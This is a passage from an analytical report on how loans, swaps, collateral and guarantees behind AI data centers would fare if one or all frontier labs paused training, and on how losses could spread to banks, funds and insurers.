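| A lab misses a computing fee | No. A swap on the cloud company covers a different company, and even a swap on the lab would probably not pay, because a service fee is not borrowed money |
| Oracle misses rent on a Stargate campus | Probably not, unless Oracle also goes bankrupt or misses a debt payment |
| A CoreWeave subsidiary misses a loan payment | Not at first, but a swap on CoreWeave could pay if CoreWeave then failed to honor its guarantee |
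| Beignet misses a payment on the Hyperion bonds | A swap on Meta would probably not pay, because Meta has guaranteed the value of the buildings and not the bonds |
| S&P cuts a company's rating | No |

Swaps on Oracle therefore give only partial protection to banks that have lent to Stargate developers.

Swaps can also change how a lender votes. An investor with $10 million of the loan and $50 million of swaps on CoreWeave might gain from a default. The DDTL 5.0 agreement has a category for a "Net Short Lender", the usual term for such an investor. Loan agreements commonly limit these lenders' votes.

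### Other loans and other terms

The DDTL 3.0 loan, which supports CoreWeave's services to OpenAI, has a clearer connection to a frontier lab. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented the lenders, describes the OpenAI contract as a long-term one. The loan's main terms resemble those of DDTL 5.0:

| | DDTL 3.0 | DDTL 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 2025 | May 2026 |
| Maximum size | $2.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
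| Customers | OpenAI | Two, with names blacked out |
| Interest rate | SOFR plus 4 percentage points | SOFR plus 4.5 percentage points |
| Final repayment | August 2030 | November 2031 |
| Guarantee from CoreWeave | Yes | Yes |
| Collateral | Nearly all the subsidiary's assets | Nearly all the subsidiary's assets |

CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) names CoreWeave as guarantor of DDTL 3.0, so a default linked to OpenAI could cost the parent company money, as in the earlier example of a neocloud with a guaranteed loan. But even with similar pricing and collateral, DDTL 3.0 might have different default clauses, such as a different minimum DSCR or more or less time to replace OpenAI.

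Lenders have also been willing to change the terms of these loans. According to CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), the company and its lenders amended the DDTL 2.0 agreement five times in its first sixteen months, and one amendment included a limited waiver. This suggests that CoreWeave could negotiate during a pause, but the evidence is not very strong. Those changes came while demand for chips was growing quickly, and lenders could be much less flexible if several labs had stopped training.

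Few agreements of this kind are public. CoreWeave files some of its own because its shares trade on a stock exchange, but it leaves out customer names and other details. The contracts for the large Stargate campuses are confidential, so a lender could have negotiated a clause that makes a long halt a default without outsiders knowing.

Loan terms can vary a lot even at one company. Under DDTL 5.5, its newest loan, CoreWeave can renew its customers' contracts when they end or rent the chips to someone else, within limits set by the loan agreement. Lenders charge 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, one point more than on DDTL 5.0, and Moody's and Fitch rate the loan as junk, at Ba2 and BB+.

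## Estimating collateral value if one lab stops or all do

After a default, lenders recover what they can from the property they seize, so their loss depends on who else wants it. If Anthropic alone stopped training, OpenAI or Google might pay well for its chips. If every lab stopped, someone would have to find another use for the chips.

Lenders could end up with four kinds of property, though seldom through one loan:

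| Collateral | Who else could use it | What could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Other labs, cloud companies, trading firms | Newer chips, breakdowns, the loss of the staff who run them |
| Buildings | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Cooling or wiring that does not suit the next tenant |
| Power connections | Almost any data center on the same site | A location that few tenants want |
| Customer contracts | A new operator that can deliver the service | A customer that cannot pay or has the right to cancel |

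The power connection may hold its value best. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure, so a buyer might want a connected site even if it planned to replace everything inside. The building is more specialized because a rack of AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for older servers, and increasingly needs liquid cooling. Ordinary servers would leave much of the power and cooling equipment unused, and future chips might require an expensive refit.

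AI chips fail often enough that a large cluster needs constant maintenance. McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026) describes $5 billion of debt that xAI raised in 2025, which gave lenders the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until the lenders had recovered their money. About 9 percent of such chips fail each year, or roughly 50 a day at Colossus. McNulty argues that much of the knowledge needed to keep a cluster running exists only in the heads of its operations team, so lenders would have to keep those people or replace them quickly.

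Lenders may not know how well a cluster works before they seize it. Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, points out that lenders cannot see what the chips they finance produce, and recommends reporting standards like those in the energy industry.

Even so, a site that suits one lab badly can be valuable to another. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips, but Anthropic agreed to rent it.

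### Chip rents in 2026

GPU rents rose for most of 2026 and fell in the autumn. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports a 38 percent rise in five months, based on the research firm's survey of companies that rent out Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The later figures below come from the data company Ornn's index of completed deals, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

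| Chip | Rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $2.35 in March | Up 38% since October 2025 |
| H200 | $6.53 in late November | Down 16% since November 11 |
| B200 | $9.07 in late November | Down 9% since November 8, but up 48% since late August |
| B300 | $10.87 in late November | Down 24% since mid-October |

The choice of price measure can matter as much as these changes. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A lender that relied on advertised prices would have overestimated its collateral's income by 29 percent.

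SpaceX's search for new tenants is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a lab gives up chips. Parekh reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23 percent below the going rate. If rented constantly at that price, the chips would earn about $2.2 billion a year, compared with $2.9 billion at the going rate.

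The gap probably overstates the effect of Anthropic's departure. Large customers usually pay less per chip. SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips that its largest customers rented for $10 to $12, then cut the small customers' price to match. Market participants also expected more supply, partly because new US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. On the other hand, Anthropic is still training models, and a halt could put far more than 50,000 chips up for rent.

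Elon Musk answered that rents were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). His company rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the large clusters behind many loans are worth more than the indexes suggest. But large training runs are a major source of demand for tightly connected chips, so an industry-wide halt to training could remove much of that extra value.

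### Useful life and resale value

Analysts disagree about how long a chip will keep earning rent. Advait Arun, a researcher at the Center for Public Enterprise, says in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026) that nobody has confirmed the useful life of AI chips, which could be about three years, though many companies say five. He adds that Nvidia and AMD push down the resale value of old chips by releasing new ones every year. The investor Michael Burry made a similar argument in November 2025, when he accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176 billion over three years.

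Recent contracts suggest that GPUs stay useful for longer. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips until 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched that model, though the individual chips may be newer. CoreWeave also found a new customer for a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price.

These contracts are weaker evidence about a halt, because companies signed them during a shortage that the labs helped to cause. SemiAnalysis found that labs were renewing their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market and supported their rents. A lab that stopped training would have less reason to renew. Very old chips do lose value. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) shows that the median advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to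 $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for chips launched between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

Resale prices are harder to establish than rents. McNulty contrasts chips with aircraft, which have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and a resale market that dates from the 1970s. Banks and investors also value Nvidia's chips less highly than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Without reliable resale prices, a lender can estimate a chip's value from the rent it should still earn:

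value = (yearly rent − running costs) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

Here n is the number of years the chip will remain useful, and r is the yearly return a buyer wants. Suppose a chip rents for $14,000 a year, about $1.60 an hour, and costs $4,000 a year to run, and the buyer wants a 12 percent return.

| Rent | Years of use left | Value of the chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 4 | $30,400 | – |
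| 30 percent lower | 4 | $17,600 | −42% |
| 30 percent lower | 2 | $9,800 | −68% |
| 30 percent lower | 6 | $23,800 | −21% |

When a chip's rent falls, its value falls by a larger percentage because the running costs stay the same. The chip's remaining years of use affect its value about as much as the rent does, but a lender can observe only the rent.

Lenders already charge for the risk of having to find new customers. On DDTL 5.5, the loan that outlasts its customer contracts, CoreWeave first offered lenders 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate and ended up paying 5.5, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*. Each extra point on the full $2.6 billion costs $26 million a year. The loan reportedly pays for capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, which would have no obvious reason to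 stop using their share if the labs paused.

### When the natural buyers are in trouble too

A seized asset can sell for much less than it could earn. Shleifer and Vishny (1992) explain why in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*. A specialized asset is worth most to other companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. But whatever ruined the owner has often hurt those companies too, and they cannot raise enough money to pay what the asset is worth to them. In an airline slump, for example, few airlines may be able to afford a jet that a bank has seized, so the bank must either wait or accept less from an outsider.

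The discount also depends on how much the rest of the industry owes. *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value* (2021) points out that when a company's competitors have borrowed heavily, more of them will try to sell the same kind of asset at the same time, and fewer will be able to buy it.

This describes the neoclouds fairly well. After the October sell-off in its bonds, CoreWeave could hardly have borrowed the money to buy a failed competitor's campus. The argument fits Alphabet and Microsoft less well because they earn most of their money from other businesses. An industry-wide halt to training might leave them with more cash, since they could cut their chip orders, but they would have less use for another campus. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that if demand for computing fell, hyperscalers might move work out of leased buildings into their own.

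A fall in price can therefore have two causes. Suppose a site cost $100 million. After an industry-wide halt to training, it might be worth only $45 million to the company best able to use it, and sell for $25 million because that company could not raise the money. Lenders might recover the $20 million difference by renting out the site until buyers could borrow again, though they would need cash for power, repairs and staff. Waiting would not restore the other $55 million unless demand for the site recovered.

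### Calculating the lenders' loss

Some lenders also have a residual value guarantee, as Hyperion's bondholders do. If the contract caps the guarantor's payment, the lenders' loss follows from two formulas:

guarantee payment = min(cap, max(0, floor − sale value))

loss = max(0, debt − sale value − guarantee payment)

Suppose the $100 million site carries $90 million of debt, and a guarantor has promised to make up the difference if the site sells for less than $90 million, up to a limit of $60 million. One lab stops training, runs out of money and defaults, and the lenders sell the site for $75 million. The guarantor pays the $15 million difference, so the lenders lose nothing.

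If every lab has stopped and the site sells for $25 million, the price is $65 million below the floor. The guarantor pays its maximum of $60 million, and the lenders lose $5 million. If the halt has also hurt the guarantor and it can pay only $30 million, the lenders lose $35 million.

The table compares these results with a $70 million chip loan that has no guarantee. All the sale values are assumptions.

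| Loan and halt | Sale value | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose | Share of the loan lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, one lab stops | $75 million | $15 million | Nothing | 0% |
| Site, all labs stop | $25 million | $60 million | $5 million | 6% |
| Site, all labs stop and the guarantor is short of money | $25 million | $30 million | $35 million | 39% |
| Chips, one lab stops | $60 million | – | $10 million | 14% |
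| Chips, all labs stop | $20 million | – | $50 million | 71% |

In this example, if the guarantor can pay, the chip lenders lose more when one lab stops than the site's lenders lose when all labs do. The guarantee fully protects the site's lenders unless the sale value falls below $30 million. If the guarantor can pay only $30 million, those lenders start losing money once the sale value falls below $60 million.

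The $75 million sale price is a plausible guess, given that SpaceX is offering the chips Anthropic returned at 23 percent below the going rent. The $25 million price is much more speculative, because the labs have never all stopped training at once.

### Whether an industry-wide halt would be worse

The example assumes that collateral is worth much less when every lab stops. That seems likely if the halt covers all AI services, but less certain if the labs stop only frontier training, because they and the cloud companies could use the idle chips to serve customers.

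Suppose half of the world's AI chips do research and training, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, and those chips all switch to serving customers. Serving capacity would double. If demand doubled every year and no new chips were added, customers would fill the extra capacity within a year.

But new chips would probably keep shipping. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that 23.3 million AI chips will ship in 2027, after 26.4 million in 2025 and 2026 combined. That would raise the total shipped since the start of 2025 by 88 percent in one year. Supply would grow almost as fast as demand in this example, so the glut could last for years.

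Recent evidence on demand is mixed. SpaceX资讯 reports that customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, spent 42 percent more on AI tokens in July, but only 1.5 percent more over August and September combined and 1.65 percent more in October. In the week to November 15, their spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier and their token use was 27 percent higher. At that pace, use would double in about three months, but a single week is weak evidence of a trend.

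Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, could take some of the older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips useful. These companies could keep running existing models even if nobody trained new ones.

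Some training campuses would be harder to convert. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that developers can build training sites far from users, while services that must respond quickly usually need to be closer. Distance would matter less for an AI agent that works on a task for an hour.

If the halt also limited new chips or new sites, existing ones could become more valuable. Something similar happened early in 2026, when server makers raised prices and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. SemiAnalysis says this tightened the rental market. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise expects that a shortage of new capacity could raise the value of existing data centers by limiting competition.

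Old chips would also stay useful for longer if nobody could buy better ones. In the earlier example, a 30 percent fall in rent took 42 percent off the value of a chip with four years of use left. If the chip stayed in use for six years instead, the loss would be only 21 percent. The two extra years would fully offset a fall in rent of about 19 percent.

The table gives rough judgments for four kinds of halt, compared with values just beforehand.

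| What stops | Chips | Finished sites with power | Unfinished sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's training | Small fall | Little change | At risk if the lab was the intended tenant |
| All frontier training | Large fall at first | Some fall, especially in remote places | Large fall |
| All frontier training, and most new chips and sites | Could rise or fall | Could rise | Severe fall if nobody can finish them |
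| All AI services | Close to worthless | Large fall, though other data centers could use the power | Severe fall |

Limits on new sites would thus help lenders with finished buildings at the expense of those that had financed construction. Any industry-wide halt could also frighten lenders enough to cause the forced sales that Shleifer and Vishny describe, even if rents held up. In November, the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise was already refusing to lend to AI cloud startups that need a lot of capital, according to SpaceX资讯.

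### When a rival takes the chips

If one lab stops training by itself, its lenders do best when a rival pays full price for the capacity. But if the rival then uses it for frontier training, the halt does little to slow AI development:

reduction in frontier training = capacity the lab frees − freed capacity that rivals use for frontier training

For example, a lab that stopped completely might free 1 gigawatt, and rivals might use 0.8 gigawatts of that to train their own models. Frontier training would then fall by only 0.2 gigawatts.

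Lenders have no financial reason to prevent the chips from being sold to a rival lab. Suppose a rival would pay $60 million for the chips behind the $70 million loan, while a company that only runs existing models would pay $45 million. Lenders would lose $10 million by selling to the rival and $25 million by selling to the other company. Keeping the chips out of frontier training would cost somebody the $15 million difference. A lab that could still pay its bills could avoid the sale by using the chips to serve its own customers.

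The conflict is sharpest during a chip shortage. Rivals then offer the most for the chips and gain the most from them, because they cannot easily find others. In a glut, a rival could rent similar chips elsewhere, so buying these would add less to its training, and the lenders would get a lower price.

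## Following losses to banks, insurers and funds

When lenders recover less than they are owed, the loss passes to whoever supplied their money. At a bank, shareholders lose first, while a private credit fund's losses go to its investors, many of which are pension plans and endowments. A pause could cause trouble beyond the AI industry if these losses were large, or if the lenders had borrowed heavily and had to cut back on other lending.

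### Who holds the debt

Lichtenberg reports that the Fed's November 2026 review put the largest US banks' exposure to companies involved in the buildout at close to $1 trillion. Only part of that exposure depends on a lab. The figure covers large technology companies, developers, SPVs, private credit funds and electric utilities, so it apparently includes ordinary lending to a company like Microsoft.

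The table shows the Fed's findings alongside the amounts Hepp estimates in Chicago Booth. Securitized debt means bonds repaid from a pool of loans or leases, and a business development company (BDC) is a US investment fund that lends mostly to smaller companies.

| Holder | What it holds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Loans to technology companies, developers, SPVs, private credit funds and utilities | Close to $1 trillion (Fed) |
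| Bond funds, insurers and pension funds | Hyperscalers' own bonds | About $520 billion (Hepp) |
| Banks and other project lenders | Debt tied to particular data centers | About $250 billion (Hepp) |
| Private credit funds and their investors | Private loans | About $200 billion (Hepp's estimate) |
| Holders of securitized debt | Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion (Hepp) |
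| Lenders to neoclouds | Loans secured on chips and other assets | About $35 billion (Hepp) |
| High-yield bond funds, life insurers and BDCs | The riskier parts of data-center debt | No official figure |

These amounts overlap. If a bank lends to a private credit fund and the fund lends to a developer, the same dollars appear in two rows. Some of the amounts are also out of date. CoreWeave alone had just under $30 billion of secured debt at the end of September, so the $35 billion figure for the whole neocloud industry is probably too low.

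Nobody has published a reliable split between life insurers, pension funds and bond funds. Gomes (2026) complained about this in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. In its November review, the Fed named the types of holder but still could not measure the private deals. A few individual holdings are public. Schmedders reports that CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager, joined CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan in 2024, and that a Fidelity mutual fund owned about $40 million of CoreWeave bonds in August 2026.

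### How a loss spreads

The simplest way for a lender to take a loss is a write-down, in which it records that a loan is worth less than it paid. Suppose a private credit fund lends a developer $100 million, of which $40 million came from the fund's investors and $60 million from a bank loan.

| Loss on the developer's loan | The fund's investors lose | The bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million (25% of their money) | Nothing |
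| 30% | $30 million (75%) | Nothing |
| 50% | $40 million (all of it) | $10 million (17% of its loan) |

In the rough order Hepp expects, private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds would take permanent losses first, and those losses would end up with pension plans, endowments, insurers owned by private equity firms, and people who invest in BDCs. Banks and traditional insurers mostly hold safer claims, but these could still fall in price. An insurer that had to sell while prices were down would turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss.

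One investor can also lose money through several investments at once. Imagine a $50 billion pension fund with $500 million in each of four investments: a hyperscaler's shares, a data-center fund, a private credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and notes from an insurer that holds AI debt. All four depend partly on the same large customer's spending. If that customer cut back, the shares might fall 30 percent, the data-center fund 20 percent, the credit fund 15 percent and the notes 5 percent. The pension fund would lose $350 million, or 0.7 percent of its assets, which would not endanger anyone's pension. The Fidelity fund's exposure is also small. Its CoreWeave bonds made up more than 1.6 percent of its portfolio, so a 25 percent loss on them would cost the fund about 0.4 percent of its value.

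Refinancing is more dangerous, because it can hurt a borrower even when all its customers are still paying. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that hyperscalers increasingly borrow through vehicles outside their balance sheets. Banks give these vehicles credit lines, and the BIS warns that trouble could spread to the banks if a vehicle cannot refinance, if private credit funds pull back at the same time, or if someone has to pay on a guarantee.

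Some funds already have less money to lend. BDC prices have fallen, funds are still limiting withdrawals, and investors are taking out more than they put in, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed review. A fund in that position may refuse to renew a sound loan because it needs the cash. But Arun told PREA Quarterly that the wave of refinancing he feared in 2025 has receded, since deals like Hyperion replaced short construction loans with bonds that last for decades. He still worries about borrowers below the hyperscalers.

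The last route runs through the wider economy and does not require a default. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) gives Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. If a halt to new computing commitments cut that spending by a quarter, builders and suppliers would lose about $320 billion of orders a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. US output would fall by less, because many of the chips are imported.

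Estimates of the economy's dependence on data center spending vary widely. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers", and he attributes nearly all US growth by late 2025 to them. PREA Quarterly cites a Federal Reserve figure of 39 percent of growth in the first three quarters of that year, which is still a large share for one kind of investment. A halt to training that let construction continue would avoid most of the damage to growth, at least until the labs had to decide whether to order more capacity.

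### Warnings about shares and warnings about debt

Many official warnings about AI are mainly about share prices, which can fall a long way without causing a default. Hepp estimates that if AI-linked shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion in a severe repricing, lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, about 1 percent as much. He calls the share-price figure an illustration and attaches no probability to it.

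The European Central Bank (ECB) has given both kinds of warning. Its comparison with the dotcom bubble was about a wave of large share offerings, which could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). In a speech that week, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić gave more weight to debt. Colliander's *ECB varnar* (2026) reports that he pointed to record borrowing, financing that outsiders struggle to understand, and competition with governments for investors' money.

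ECB president Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament on November 6 that losses would reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because its exposure to AI debt "remains low for now". She expects the borrowing to grow substantially. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published later that month, says a correction would have a limited direct effect on euro area banks but could reach them through their links with funds and insurers. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) notes that rules to contain risks across the financial system are less developed for funds and insurers than for banks.

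In May 2026, the ECB simulated a "severe shock" to private credit markets worldwide and found "limited" direct losses for euro area institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Because the shock covered all private credit, not just lending for AI, the result is reassuring about Europe's position in 2026. It is less informative about the United States, where more of the lenders are.

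According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed likewise called the banking system sound and resilient. Its main concern is that large technology companies may have to absorb losses from weaker companies they support, so they could lose more than their balance sheets suggest.

In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87 percent of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. According to Yicai, their worries also included high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the 87 percent figure does not measure concern about debt alone.

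Some earlier assessments are already out of date. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was unlikely to become a systemic crisis, because companies were not paying for the boom with debt. Two months later, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. The BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate. Companies then issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt by October 2026. Gourinchas may still be right that a bust would stay contained, but companies are now borrowing to pay for the boom.

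### The fall in autumn 2026

Investors lost confidence in AI debt in the autumn of 2026, which gives some idea of how they might react to a frightening announcement. Worldwide sales of new AI debt fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh.

That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because June included two unusually large deals, SpaceX's first investment-grade bond sale and the vehicle for Anthropic's chips. If Parekh's total includes both, they made up about half of it. The Fed's count of $680 billion, or roughly $68 billion a month, might be a fairer starting point. September was still about two-thirds below that average, although the two counts may not cover the same deals.

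Shares in companies that supply the AI boom also fell, losing $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, according to Schmedders. That is about a third of the fall in Hepp's severe scenario.

Schmedders reports that funds run by Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, put about $18 billion into Meta's Hyperion debt in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center in April 2026. By late October, they had sold about half of each, or roughly $14 billion in all, at a profit. The Hyperion bonds had traded at 107 cents on the dollar in February. Pimco avoided the later fall in prices on the debt it sold, but the risk remains in the financial system, now held by other investors whose names are mostly unknown.

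The damage was concentrated among AI borrowers. CoreWeave's bond yields passed 15 percent, and banks struggled to sell their Oracle-linked loans. But the Fed's review, which used information up to October 28, found that the extra interest investment-grade companies paid over government bonds had hardly changed, and that on junk bonds had risen only slightly. Lagarde adds that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies.

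The available evidence points to ordinary financial and political causes:

- Projects were running late. At least 47 large data centers had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned US pipeline credible, according to reports that Parekh collected.
- Interest rates were rising. Long-term government bond yields had reached their highest levels in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).
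- Some large technology companies had published disappointing results or spending plans, which Lagarde says markets reacted to.
- Investors had a great deal of new debt to absorb, which Schmedders gives as the reason bond prices fell after Pimco sold.
- A Chinese lab released a free model in July that came close to the leading American ones, which could reduce demand for paid AI services.

The dates also make a safety decision an unlikely cause. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, when September's debt sales were almost over. Axios reported the staff fears at OpenAI and Anthropic on November 24, after the $4.2 trillion loss. Safety policy may have played a small part, since US lawmakers proposed in July to let the government shut down the most powerful models. Hepp lists the proposal among the events that could weaken demand, but he does not estimate its effect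 on prices.

Some investors resumed funding within weeks. SpaceX, Oracle and Anthropic each raised $20 billion or more in October or November, and AI shares rallied at the end of November. Confidence in the weaker borrowers recovered less, and the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record high in December. A pause announced in such a market would probably also affect weaker borrowers more. SpaceX or Alphabet would pay more to borrow, while a neocloud might be unable to borrow without pledging a customer's contract.

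### AI debt beside the financial system

Outstanding public debt tied to AI exceeds $1.1 trillion, about a tenth of the US corporate bond market, which was worth roughly $11 trillion in 2025. AI-related debt makes up a much larger share of new borrowing, 31 percent of investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies in 2026, so its share of the whole market is growing.

A widely quoted figure from October 2025 already put AI debt at $1.2 trillion. PREA Quarterly notes that this made it the largest part of the investment-grade market, ahead of US banks. That figure must measure something different from the Fed's, because companies issued hundreds of billions of dollars of new debt in the following year. It probably includes all the debt of companies connected to AI, whatever they borrowed it for.

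US banks had roughly $2.5 trillion of equity in 2025. Their trillion dollars of exposure equals about 40 percent of that, but strong companies owe much of the money. A 5 percent loss on the whole trillion would be $50 billion, or 2 percent of the banks' equity.

In its 2025 stress test, the Fed calculated that 22 large banks could lose about $550 billion in a deep recession and still meet their minimum capital requirements. Hepp's worst case is a loss of $140 billion, about a quarter of that amount, and he expects banks to bear only a small part of it.

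Trouble at one lab would cost even less. The banks' four construction loans for Stargate campuses total about $58 billion. If the banks lost 39 percent of that, the worst result for the site in the earlier collateral example, they would lose about $23 billion. That would hurt the lead banks and could end lending to new campuses for years, but it would not threaten the banking system.

### Whether the losses would stay contained

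The best reason to expect the system to absorb the losses is that many of the lenders cannot face a run. In 2008, banks had funded risky assets with short-term borrowing and had to sell when that funding disappeared. Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply "patient capital" that suits long-lived assets. A pension fund that owes money in twenty years can wait while a data center's owner finds a new tenant. Slok also cites research showing that insurers tend to steady prices in a downturn.

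Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which arranges AI debt, but Hepp reaches a similar conclusion. Hepp expects late projects, renegotiated loans and gradual write-downs over years rather than a sudden crisis.

Slok's argument works better for buildings than for chips. A pension fund that waited five years for a new tenant could own a useful building full of worthless chips. Some investors are also less patient than he suggests, as the withdrawals from BDCs show.

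Guarantees could fail too, because Broadcom, like Nvidia, depends on selling AI chips. Hepp compares Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders with the guarantees of the bond insurers that failed to protect investors in 2008. The technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments could also magnify losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), which reports a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr.

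Barr also worries that secrecy can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". After a pause, an investor who could not tell which insurers had lent to the affected lab might sell all insurers' bonds. Insurers with no AI debt would then pay more to borrow. Gradual write-downs, which Hepp counts as a source of stability, could prolong the uncertainty, since a fund that had not yet reported its losses would look the same as one that had none.

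The total could also exceed Hepp's range. The credit losses he estimates equal 6 to 13 percent of the debt he counts. If the hyperscalers repaid their bonds in full, the remaining $545 billion would have to lose 11 to 26 percent to produce those losses. That rate seems reasonable for a sharp fall in confidence, but it could be too low for a long halt by every lab, when chips might lose most of their value. Schmedders cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Shareholders would bear much of that shortfall before lenders lost anything, but it would leave many borrowers with little protection against a pause.

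On current figures, a default connected to one lab looks like a problem for its lenders and their investors. An industry-wide halt could do much more harm, mostly through canceled investment and refused refinancing. A loss of $320 billion in builders' orders in one year would be more than twice Hepp's highest estimate of credit losses. Central banks might also be slow to help, because they were raising interest rates in 2026 to contain inflation, according to the ECB.

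## Government support for AI infrastructure debt

Google's and Nvidia's guarantees cover only some AI debts, and both companies depend partly on the AI industry. The federal government has far more money and could guarantee the debts of any borrower it chose. OpenAI's finance chief raised that possibility in November 2025, and the White House rejected it the next day. Since then, politicians and executives have argued over bailouts, government shareholdings and nationalization.

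### The backstop controversy of November 2025

OpenAI had already asked Washington for help. In March 2025 it recommended "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, according to a letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). On October 27, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sent the White House science office two more specific requests:

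- Congress should extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI data centers, AI server production and electrical grid parts.
- The government should offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers, including those that make transformers and other scarce grid equipment.

The letter did not ask for loan guarantees for the data centers themselves, but Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, appeared to do so at a *Wall Street Journal* event on November 5. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* reports that she said OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support to finance its chips. She described the government's part as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop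 for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing".

Late that night, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. She wrote that she had meant that building industrial capacity "requires the private sector and government playing their part" (quoted in Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). This explanation fits the October letter better than her answer on stage does.

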